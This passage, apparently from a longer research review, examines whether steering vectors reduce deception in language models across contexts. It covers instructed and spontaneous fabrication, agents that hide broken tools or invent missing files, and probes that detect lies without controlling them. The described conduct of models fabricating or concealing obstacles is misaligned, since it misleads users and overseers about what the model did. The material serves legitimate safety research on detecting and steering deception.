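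### Uneven effects without any rotation

A vector can have very different effects in two contexts even if the gradient is the same in both. Suppose that a push always adds 2 to the log-odds of an honest answer, whatever the context. (Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%; negative values mean that the dishonest answer is more likely.)

| Log-odds without steering | Honest answers without steering | Honest answers with steering |
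|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The vector does exactly the same thing in all four contexts, although judging by the percentages alone, it seems to work only in the middle two. The model in the top row starts so far towards dishonesty that it needs a larger push. Adding 8 would bring it to 88%, and the same push would bring the model in the third row to almost 100%. One direction at one strength is therefore enough here, provided the larger push doesn't damage the text.

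However, a different baseline can't reverse the effect of steering. Probability always rises with log-odds, so steering that increases the log-odds raises the probability from any starting point. A different baseline also can't explain uneven effects measured in log-odds, such as Ying and colleagues' finding that steering did almost nothing on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

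### Context as evidence, steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns the baseline explanation into a mathematical model that makes numerical predictions. It treats a language model as having a degree of belief that it should act out some trait, such as psychopathy. In this account, examples in the prompt are evidence for the trait, and steering changes the prior, which is the language model's belief before it sees any evidence.

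In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds after seeing evidence are the prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. If steering adds to the prior, all the terms simply add up:

log-odds of the trait = k + aα + γN^(1−d)

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant k is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before.

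The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and the log-odds of a trait depend only on the amount of its own direction, then adding more of that direction has the same effect whatever else the activation contains. The gradient g is then the same in every context. The model therefore assumes the constant gradient that the fixed-vector claim requires, and its fit to data tests that assumption.

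A made-up case shows how examples and steering trade off. Let k = −6, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, so that the log-odds of the trait without steering are −6 + √N. The trait then reaches even odds at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Near even odds, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the behaviour abruptly.

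To test the model, Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered in line with a trait, then asked whether a statement was something it would say. The answer that matched the trait was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest. The traits were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. They computed the steering vector as a difference of means.

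They fitted the four constants to part of the data and used them to predict the model's behaviour at the steering strengths they had left out. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science.

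Much of that correlation must come from the rise from 0% to 100%, which any S-shaped curve would share. The crossing points are a stricter test. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of examples at the crossing points was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

This is good evidence that, on average, a vector can keep its effect even when the context completely changes the language model's behaviour. The main limit is the averaging. For each number of examples, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and fitted their model to the average behaviour, so steering could have had the opposite effect after some sequences without making the fit poor. All the examples in a prompt also supported the same trait. The experiment didn't test anything like the chakras conversation, and none of the traits was honesty itself.

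The additive pattern also fails when steering is too strong. It held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the three darker traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 for nihilism. Well beyond those ranges, the model's answers drifted towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after many examples. If the examples have already brought a trait close to 100%, very strong steering towards the trait therefore lowers it. The effect reverses although the gradient does not, so a reversal at one strength can't refute a fixed direction. In another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

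Recomputing a steering vector for a new context can change its direction without making it steer better. In a side experiment, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the vector with examples already in the prompt. Adding a single example sharply lowered its cosine similarity with the original vector. After they scaled the vectors to the same length, the new ones steered less well than the original, a result they found counterintuitive and couldn't explain.

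### Inputs on which steering backfires

The belief-updating model has only the baseline vary between contexts. Other things can vary too, and each leaves a different trace in the log-odds.

| What differs between contexts | Effect of the same push on the log-odds | Can one direction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the baseline | The same everywhere | Yes, at one strength |
| The length of the gradient | Larger in some contexts, never reversed | Yes, though the best strength may vary |
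| The angle of the gradient | Uneven, and reversed for a badly chosen vector | Yes, with a longer push |
| The gradients cancel out | Not positive in at least one context, for any vector | No |

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine how steering affects individual inputs. They used two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets tested for a personality trait or a worrying tendency such as seeking power, and one was TruthfulQA.

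For each question, the researchers recorded the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers, which is the log-odds of one answer over the other. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope measures how well steering works on that question, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite effect.

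The slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and every set included some negative slopes. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a reversed effect. Differing baselines alone can't explain this, because all the questions for a given trait would then have had the same slope. Gradients that differ only in length can't explain the reversed effects either.

The answer format partly explains why the vectors worked better on some questions than on others. The researchers had balanced the training examples so that the answer showing the trait was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better when that answer was a particular letter or word. The letter or word that worked better varied by trait, although "Yes" usually worked better than "No". This bias accounted for much of the variation between questions for some traits, but left most of it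 unexplained for others.

The two-number example shows how such a bias could produce reversed effects without ruling out a common direction. If the first number represents the trait and the second a tendency to say "yes", the gradient could be (1, 2) when "Yes" is the answer that shows the trait and (1, −2) when "No" is.

- The vector (1, 1) has products of 3 and −1, so it backfires on every question whose trait answer is "No".
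- The vector (1, 0) has a product of 1 in both cases, so it works on all the questions.

Balancing the examples makes the average "Yes" and "No" activations cancel out of the difference of means. But the resulting vector may not be perpendicular to the gradient for saying "yes", so adding it can still change how likely the model is to say "yes". This explanation is a conjecture, because Tan and colleagues didn't measure gradients. A similar effect might explain the reversal after the chakras conversation, where the vector pushed the model towards "yes" in the first place.

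Tan and colleagues also deliberately changed the context between extracting a vector and applying it. In some tests, they extracted the vector under an ordinary system prompt and applied it with a user message instructing the model to show or suppress the trait. In others, they extracted it with one instruction in the system prompt and applied it with the opposite instruction in the user's message. For TruthfulQA, the two instructions were that the model always responds truthfully and that it always responds untruthfully.

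Traits that responded well to steering when the prompt stayed the same mostly still did when it changed. The rank correlation between steerability in the two conditions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, steering was somewhat weaker after the change, particularly in Qwen. So changing the instructions didn't generally reverse the average effect of a vector that had worked well before.

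A vector carried over less well when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave more differently, but the relation was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). As the model's behaviour under the two prompts diverged, the cosine similarity between the vectors extracted under them fell much more consistently (−0.63 and −0.86). The vectors' directions therefore differed considerably more than their effectiveness fell, as one would expect if a common direction could work under both prompts with a moderate loss of effectiveness.

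An honesty steering vector derived from ordinary prompts should transfer worst when a prompt has made the model behave unusually dishonestly, which is when a safety team needs the vector most.

### How many reversed effects belong to the vector?

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated these measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 of the multiple-choice sets. They extracted each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Steering lowered the log-odds of the intended answer on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across traits.

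These figures count every decrease, however small, so they overstate how often steering would change an answer for the worse. A vector unrelated to the trait would produce a figure of 50%. For traits near 50%, the researchers may have failed to find a direction, in which case the results are little evidence of whether one exists.

They also extracted vectors using seven types of training prompt. Some included an instruction to show or suppress the trait, some included five worked examples, some already contained the answer, and some combined these. Vectors for the same trait from different types of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they steered about equally well on average, and no type was clearly best. A trait that was hard to steer with one vector was usually hard to steer with the others.

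Braun's thesis, which extends this work, reports that two vectors for the same trait often succeeded on different individual questions, however. Vectors from the prompts with five examples tended to do better on questions where many of the others did worse. Many of the reversed effects would apparently disappear with another reasonable vector, so they look more like faults of a particular vector than signs that the trait's direction had reversed on those questions.

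Lampinen and colleagues reported the reversal in Gemma for a single extracted direction, so results from other vectors for the same trait would have been a useful check.

### Predicting reliability from the training examples

Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training activations help predict how well a vector will steer. The first is directional agreement among the training questions. Each question gives a difference between the activation for the trait's answer and the activation for the other answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the individual differences had a higher cosine similarity with their average. The second property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. The groups overlapped for the traits that were hardest to steer.

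The more the difference vectors disagree in direction, the more they cancel out when averaged, and the shorter their average is. In the thesis, a typical difference vector was about twice as long as the average vector for the traits that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

If all the individual differences are equally long, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest traits and below 0.25 for the hardest. The component that all the questions share then makes up about a quarter of a typical difference's squared length for the easiest traits and less than a sixteenth for the hardest. So even a vector that steers well leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers to a particular question.

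Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. He suggests that such behaviours need more flexible interventions than adding a fixed vector. This would favour a direction that is selected or computed rather than fixed. He attributes the failures to disagreement in direction rather than to a badly chosen strength, because the length of the individual differences varied by similar proportions for easy and hard traits.

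The link is a correlation across traits, as he acknowledges, and one of his results is evidence against a simple causal explanation. Training prompts with instructions or worked examples made the individual differences agree much more closely. With only ten pairs of examples, some types of prompt gave a vector whose cosine similarity with the final vector was above 0.95 for most traits. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the rest. A likely reason is that the same instruction shifts every activation in much the same way, so the differences agree because of the instruction rather than the trait. High agreement among training examples is therefore not enough to show that a vector represents the intended behaviour, including when researchers extract honesty vectors with honest and dishonest system prompts.

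All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, where a single token decides the answer. In a free-form answer, the model has many more chances to disclose or conceal something, and steering one token the wrong way may matter less. The one-third figure therefore doesn't measure how often honesty steering backfires in conversation.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Vectors that are almost perpendicular can steer equally well because, to first order, only the product v · g affects the score. Adding anything perpendicular to g therefore leaves the effect unchanged. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so an engineer could add any of 4,095 independent directions to a steering vector without altering its first-order effect on honesty in a given context. Preserving its effect in each of ten contexts still leaves at least 4,086 such directions.

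Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, about the model's entire output rather than a single score. Write J for the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits of all the possible next tokens. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and to a first approximation v and v + v₀ produce the same output. No experiment that looks only at outputs could then determine which of the two the model "really" uses. The researchers call steering vectors non-identifiable for this reason.

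The argument is sound for one activation, but the paper's definition of equivalent vectors requires the same output for *every* prompt. J changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect in one context may have one in another. The set of vectors that have no effect in any context could be much smaller than the set for a single prompt, or even empty. This difference matters when asking whether one direction can work across contexts.

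Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with truthfulness as one of five traits. They steered with a difference-of-means vector, then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to it and steered again. An automatic classifier scored the outputs on 100 test prompts. For truthfulness, the average difference between the two sets of scores was about 0.09 standard deviations in both models, well below 0.2, the conventional threshold under which a difference is considered negligible.

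They also compared the difference of means with the direction along which the training activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. For truthfulness in Qwen, the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.32), and the scores differed by about 0.1.

These tests are weaker than they look. Two vectors will produce similar scores if both work or if neither does much, and comparing one steered output with another can't distinguish these cases. This is a particular concern for the direction of greatest variation, which has no natural sign. The calculation could just as well have returned the opposite vector, and to a first approximation, a vector and its opposite can't both make a model more truthful. A random vector of length 1 may also be small compared with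 the steering vector, and most random directions have little effect. Finally, the classifier judged truthfulness from the text alone, without checking any facts.

The weaker point, that many vectors can have the same effect on one behaviour, doesn't depend on these experiments. It also means that a vector can still work after fine-tuning has rotated the direction, as Herbster and colleagues' vector did. Suppose the gradient was (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (1, 1) afterwards. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both, so it steers exactly as well as before, even though the gradient has turned by 45 degrees.

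Comparing the old vector with one extracted from the fine-tuned model is informative only if the extraction method is stable. Braun and colleagues found that repeated extractions gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99 when they used at least 200 examples and the same type of prompt. A much lower similarity after fine-tuning would then reflect a change in the model rather than chance. But it would show only that the difference between the activations for honest and dishonest answers had changed. Testing whether steering needs a new direction would require applying both vectors to both versions of the model and comparing the four results.

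## Whether steering vectors carry over between kinds of deception

Luikham ran this kind of four-way comparison on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, taking one set of vectors from instructed deception and another from spontaneous deception, then testing each set on both kinds of prompt. If one direction controls deception in general, vectors from either source should work on both.

### Swapping vectors between instructed and spontaneous deception

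As in the delivery and factory scenarios, every system prompt stated a fact that the user then asked about. The instructed prompts also defined several kinds of deception and ended with an order to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from OpenAI, labeled each spontaneous answer as honest, fabricating or omitting. Each instructed answer was labeled with the behavior its prompt had ordered.

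For each kind of deception in each setting, Luikham computed one difference-of-means vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and another over the tokens of the answer. Luikham added the vectors at layers 19 to 32, on every token, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission. The table shows the results for vectors from the last prompt token. A strength of −1 steers the model away from deception, and +1 steers it towards deception.

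| Prompt | Scored for | No steering | Instructed vector, −1 | Instructed vector, +1 | Spontaneous vector, −1 | Spontaneous vector, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempts the model to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Tempts the model to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Orders deception | Fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | – | 37.8 | – |
| Orders deception | Omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | – | 40.2 | – |
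| Orders honesty | Fabrication | 0.4 | – | 78.3 | – | 22.4 |
| Orders honesty | Omission | 2.3 | – | 82.1 | – | 80.9 |

Vectors from instructed deception also worked on spontaneous deception, whether added or subtracted. Vectors from spontaneous deception transferred less well to instructed deception. When the prompt ordered the model to fabricate, the spontaneous vector left the score at 37.8, while the instructed vector lowered it to 6.9. The spontaneous vectors outperformed the instructed ones only on spontaneous omission.

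Luikham suggests that instructed deception leaves a more explicit trace in the activations and so yields a stronger vector. The experiment's design may also contribute, because the instructed honest and deceptive answers come from the same scenarios with different instructions, so most features of the scenarios cancel out in the difference of means. The spontaneous honest and deceptive answers come from different scenarios, so other differences between those scenarios end up in the vector.

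Every steered score in the table lies outside the range that six random vectors produced at the same strength. The random vectors disturbed the model less. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.8 to at most 5.3 with random vectors and to between 7.3 and 9.1 with the real ones. But disturbance alone can't explain the results, since it wouldn't raise deception with one sign of the vector and lower it with the other. The answers also stayed readable, with an average coherence of 93 to 100 on the spontaneous prompts and 82 to 94 on the instructed ones.

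The fall in spontaneous fabrication from 6.2 to 1.3 is hard to interpret because the model rarely fabricated without steering. Luikham therefore looked only at the scenarios where it did. At α = −1, the instructed vector brought 96.6% of these answers below a fabrication score of 50, the spontaneous vector 86.2%, and random vectors 35% on average. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 answers out of 29. If there were 29 answers, the 95% intervals are about 83% to 99% and 69% to 95%, both far above the random average. But the test measures only fabrication, so an answer that changed from a false statement to an evasion would count as a success.

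Luikham also rated 120 of the spontaneous answers by hand. The judge's ratings matched the hand ratings in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission. Errors of that size couldn't produce a rise from 6.2 to 84.8, but they make the gap between 17.4 and 14.0 uninformative. All of these results come from one model, with scenarios that another model wrote.

### Nearly perpendicular vectors that both work

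At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous vectors from the last prompt token had a cosine similarity of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, where chance is about 0.01. The vectors from the answer's tokens were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.44. Going by cosines, one would expect the answer-token vectors to transfer better. Instead, the nearly perpendicular ones gave the best results. (Luikham steered layers 19 to 32, so the values at layer 35 don't prove that the vectors were perpendicular where they were added.)

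The gradient argument implies that two nearly perpendicular vectors can both work in both settings. The instructed vector worked on both kinds of prompt, so an engineer wouldn't need to choose between the two vectors or use the direction midway between them.

The instructed vector may transfer to spontaneous deception only because it encodes an order. At the last prompt token, the two groups of instructed prompts differ mainly in whether they order the model to deceive or to be honest. Adding the vector to another prompt might therefore act like adding an order to deceive, and subtracting it like adding an order to be honest. That would be useful to an engineer, but it wouldn't show that the two kinds of deception share a mechanism. Transfer in the other direction is weaker but is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because the prompts used to build the spontaneous vector contained no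 order to deceive. Subtracting that vector cut instructed fabrication from 91.0 to 37.8.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

When Luikham subtracted the answer-token vectors to reduce deception, some of them increased it. The table gives the deception scores on spontaneous prompts, with coherence in brackets.

| Answer-token vector | No steering | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 6.2 (100) | 1.1 (100) | 2.0 (100) | 10.9 (93) |
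| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 (100) | 2.3 (100) | 20.4 (99) | 35.8 (80) |
| Instructed omission | 49.7 (100) | 31.8 (100) | 26.3 (99) | 61.1 (92) |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 (100) | 37.4 (99) | 55.2 (82) | 75.4 (56) |

The spontaneous vectors backfired even on the kind of prompt they came from, so these aren't failures of transfer. The results show that a fixed vector doesn't work in every context at the higher strengths, but a fixed direction still might, because all four vectors reduced deception at half strength.

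Subtracting the spontaneous fabrication vector most likely raised fabrication by damaging the model. At full strength, subtraction raised perplexity from 4.8 to 44, although the judge still gave the answers 99 for coherence. A damaged model may mix up facts it has just read, and the judge would score the false statements as fabrication. Nobody has checked this, but it would also explain why *adding* the vector raised fabrication to 40.8. In the hand-rated sample, the judge scored damaged text higher than people did. For answers it gave less than 90 for coherence, its average was 50 and the human average was 24.

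On prompts that ordered omission, no tested strength of the spontaneous omission vector from the answer's tokens both reduced omission and left the text readable. At half strength the omission score barely changed (79.7, against 79.9 without steering). At full strength it rose to 95.2 and coherence fell to 48. The corresponding vector from the last prompt token halved the score, so the problem was in how the vector was extracted.

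### Good detectors that steer badly

Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous answers to instructed deception than the reverse, while the vectors showed the opposite pattern. Probes trained on spontaneous answers detected instructed deception with 98% balanced accuracy, while those trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous answers. An instructed probe that also classified the kind of deception recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Yet the instructed fabrication vector, taken from the same answer tokens, raised spontaneous fabrication from 6.2 to 41.0. A researcher who chose the source of a fabrication vector by how well its probe transferred would therefore have chosen the weaker vector.

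The spontaneous vectors from the last prompt token are a more extreme case, since a probe at that token did barely better than guessing. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe had to separate honest answers from both fabrication and omission at once, while each vector came from only one kind of deception. A separate probe for each kind might have done better.

A direction can also detect a feature of a question without controlling how the model responds to it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied what four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters do when a question mentions something that doesn't exist. One direction separated real from invented names perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely changed whether the model declined to answer and tended to make fabrication worse. The direction that did control refusal was a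 weak detector of invented names. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.20 in every model.

In a study of hallucination by Galeone and colleagues, turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised the refusal rate on a held-out test from 13% to 60%. That turn would raise the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12–0.20 to about 0.37–0.45. So a good detector may need only a modest correction to become a usable steering vector, provided a direction that steers is already known. Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine to predict whether a direction will steer. Because their study didn't test lying, it is only indirect evidence about deception.

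*Rift* reports a direction that detected lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B but neither produced nor removed them. The direction was the average difference between the model's activations when lying in a role-play and when answering plainly. Adding it removed the correct word from all eight answers, which looked like lying at first. But the answers were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest, and none met a stricter test that required a plausible false answer. At moderate strength, the model said it wasn't sure.

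Zero successes in eight attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 37%. The direction may also have represented something other than deception. All the lies followed a prompt that began a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the difference of means includes the shift into fiction. That would explain both the excellent detection and the storybook answers. However, a direction from a bluffing game did no better. In the same paper, steering helped a little in GPT-2 small, a much older model fine-tuned to lie after a trigger word. The average number of correct answers to 20 held-out questions rose from 7.7 to 10.0 over three runs.

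The eight false successes also show that a loose criterion can make a steering effect appear where there is none. Any vector strong enough to garble the text will remove the right answer, so tests that count a steered model as deceptive whenever it stops answering correctly need a coherence check and a comparison with random vectors that disrupt the text to a similar degree.

### Changing a model's verdict without changing its answers

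Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for the same gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed the last five words from each of 306 true statements and placed the shortened statements after a system prompt that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. The statements were the same under both prompts, so any difference in the activations had to come from the system prompt. They extracted one direction from the difference of means, one from logistic regression, and one from a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

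They then tested these directions on two other kinds of deception. In AI Liar, a set of 27 paired scenarios, the same answer is honest in one version and a lie in the other. For example, a salesperson tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and the system prompt determines whether this is true. In Roleplaying, which has 371 scenarios, a character has an incentive to lie. In one scenario, a student who missed a deadline through procrastination wants an extension. When used to detect deception, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.99 on AI Liar and 0.65 on Roleplaying.

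The researchers measured the effect of steering in two ways. For the readout, they steered the model while it read an honest transcript, then asked it whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. A readout of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model judged honest transcripts as it normally judges deceptive ones. For behaviour, they had the steered model write its own answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them for deception from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for the difference of means, where α = 1 is a shift equal to the difference between the average honest and deceptive activations.

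| Test set | Measure | −1 | No steering | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | Readout | −0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| AI Liar | Deception in answers | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Roleplaying | Readout | −0.02 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Roleplaying | Deception in answers | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

A detector that was nearly perfect on AI Liar hardly changed the model's answers there. On Roleplaying, strong steering made the model more likely to call honest transcripts deceptive but did not make its own answers more deceptive.

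In a similar experiment on sycophancy, the sycophancy grade and the readout moved in opposite directions. At α = 1, a difference-of-means vector raised the average grade on maths questions from 1.0 to 9.4, while the readout fell to −0.92. At α = 0.5 and α = 2, the grade was close to 1. A study that reported only the readout would have missed the only setting where the vector strongly changed behaviour, although coherence there was only 4.2 out of 10.

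These results are weak evidence that deception vectors fail to transfer, because the researchers never showed that theirs changed deceptive behaviour at all. They did not run the behavioural test on the training set, where every prompt asks for a fact. They also used the readout to choose which layers to steer, and took all three directions from answer tokens, the position that gave Luikham the less reliable vectors.

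The test could also have missed a moderate effect, because each average covers only 24 answers. If individual grades had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 0.9, so the test could easily miss a real rise of 1 point. On Roleplaying, all three directions raised the deception grade at both α = 0.5 and α = 1, by 0.8 points on average. The study has no comparison with random vectors, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. The unsteered answers to AI Liar averaged only 5.1 out of 10 for coherence, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the grading.

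Bajwa and Poesio say they tested only whether steering induces deception, but their negative strengths also tested whether it suppresses deception on Roleplaying prompts. Those prompts contain an incentive to lie, and the unsteered model already averaged 6.7 for deception on them. At α = −1, the three directions lowered that grade by less than 0.3 points.

### Making a model exploitative but not deceptive

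Berg and Lulla (2026) report in *Exploitation Without Deception* that a vector for bad conduct in general need not make a model lie. They contrasted answers from a ruthless persona with answers from a kind one to find three sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with labels such as "manipulation and control", and then strengthened those features. The model rated what it would do in 12 short scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for worse conduct. The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. The score for claiming credit for a team's work rose from 2 to 4, but the scores for the two deception items, concealing a car's defect from a buyer and letting a colleague take the blame, stayed at 1.

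In a separate game, the model knew the payoffs of two options and sent a message to a player who would trust it. Neither steering nor a prompt telling the model to be deeply Machiavellian changed any of its choices in six scenarios, so the game probably can't detect changes in deception. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model kept sending the same message, which also suggests it was recommending one option by default.

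The two deception items are more informative. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 items averaged 4.83. If both deception items had stayed at 1, the average could not have exceeded 4.33, so they must have risen. The items can therefore register deception, but steering did not change their scores. However, both scores started at the bottom of the scale, where steering might have a real effect that is too small to change the digit the model reports.

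The conclusion also depends on what counts as deception. Berg and Lulla classify letting a useful misunderstanding persist as exploitation. Steering raised the score for that item from 2.0 to 3.6 and made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both are omissions that leave someone with a false belief. The study used five trials per condition and two deception items, so it shows at most that these features don't increase every kind of deception. The researchers didn't look for a separate deception direction, so the study doesn't show that there is one.

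### Steering just before the model decides

A steering vector could work on several kinds of deception if it acts when the model settles on deceiving, before the details of the lie matter. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for that moment in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. They built five situations that reward deception without telling the model to deceive: a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving investment advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. They stopped the model's reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They called a sentence a commitment point if adding it raised that share by more than 30 percentage points.

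Not all deceptive reasoning traces contained a commitment point. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 58% did, on average about two-thirds of the way through. In GPT-OSS-20B, only 16% did.

The researchers used only the card game to select a small set of attention heads, which are components of each layer's attention mechanism. They then replaced those heads' activations during the deceptive sentence with activations from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. In the other four situations, this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Replacing randomly chosen heads typically lowered it by less than 15%. The heads chosen on the card game therefore worked well in the other situations, but the replacement activations came from each situation itself, so the experiment didn't use one vector everywhere.

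A smaller experiment tested a steering vector from the card game in five situations. The researchers computed the vector in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by averaging the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads. Starting from reasoning that usually led to deception, they added the vector for the next 50 tokens. With ten such starting points per situation, the deception rate fell in all five, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The rules of each situation determined what counted as deception, which avoided errors from a judge. But in the maze, every move off the shortest path counted, including honest mistakes. The effect is modest, perhaps because the steering stopped after 50 tokens and the model could still commit to deception later.

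In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) steered agents, models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. Each of the five types of task contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, which Qwen3-14B could either report or hide, for instance by inventing the file. No one told it to deceive or rewarded it for doing so.

A detector read the agent's activations before the step that revealed what it would do. If the detector predicted deception, the researchers added an honesty vector at every layer. The vector was a difference of means, averaged over the five task types. Before steering, the 500 test runs were split evenly between honest and deceptive ones.

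| Outcome of the 500 runs | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50.0% | 71.6% |
| Deceptive | 50.0% | 27.0% |
| Invalid | 0% | 1.4% |

The detector flagged 264 runs, of which 216 were deceptive before steering. Steering made 121 of those 216 honest and 7 invalid, and left 88 deceptive. Of the 48 honest runs flagged by mistake, 35 stayed honest and 13 became deceptive.

Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with random vectors, which matters because Luikham's random vectors ended 35% of fabrications. Comparing steering's effects on deceptive and honest runs offers a rough substitute. Steering changed 56% of the deceptive runs to honest and 27% of the honest ones (13 runs) to deceptive. If it had only disrupted fragile decisions, it might have changed similar shares of both groups. The gap suggests a real push towards honesty, unless the deceptive runs were simply easier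 to change.

The tests used the same five types of task as the vector's training data. They show that one direction can reduce spontaneous deception across several related types of task, but not that it would work on a new type.

The detector performed just as well without the last seven steps before the decision (AUROC 0.90) as with them (0.89). Right after the first step of a run, however, it did no better than chance. An agent's activations may therefore make it possible to switch on a steering vector before the deceptive act, but not from the start of the task. The detector used a nonlinear comparison across all layers, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the honesty vector would detect deception or how well the detector's own signal would steer the model.

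### Which transfers hold up

The evidence is strongest for transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B, because the effects are large, reverse when the vector's sign is flipped, and far exceed those of random vectors. Transfer from spontaneous to instructed deception passes the same checks but is less complete. Merrill and Srivastava also report transfer from bluffing at cards to four other situations, with a much smaller effect. Herbster and colleagues' four honesty tests also suggest transfer, but only when steering towards honesty.

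Model size may contribute to the failures, since the clearest ones occurred in models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the card-game vector worked in a model with 7 billion. The token and layer a vector is taken from seem at least as important, since Luikham got both strong control and backfiring from the same model and the same answers.

High accuracy in detecting deception doesn't predict control over it. On AI Liar, detection reached an AUROC of 0.99 but steering produced almost no change in behaviour, while some of Luikham's strongest vectors came from a position where a probe performed close to chance. None of these studies steered after a long conversation that had changed the model's role, so they don't show whether the vectors that transfer here would still work after the chakras conversation.

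## Whether choosing or computing the direction from the context does better

If a conversation can change what a steering vector does, an engineer could vary the vector with the context. Some methods choose a direction for each input from a small set, and others compute a new one from the current activation. Several beat fixed vectors on benchmarks, but they usually change more than the direction, so a higher score can have several causes.

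Two of these methods have results on truthfulness, both from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as which subjects Einstein failed at school. A judge model rates whether each answer is truthful. It also rates whether the answer is informative, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. These ratings measure whether answers are factually true, not whether the model is honest. Each question is also asked on its own, without an earlier conversation like the chakras role-play, so the only context that varies is the question.

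### Choosing from a small set

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suppose that truthful answers occupy several regions of activation space and that different inputs therefore need different routes to them.

1. Record the output of each attention head on truthful and untruthful answers, and keep the heads in which a probe best tells the two apart.
2. In each of these heads, divide the truthful activations into a few clusters (between two and six), and the untruthful activations into the same number.
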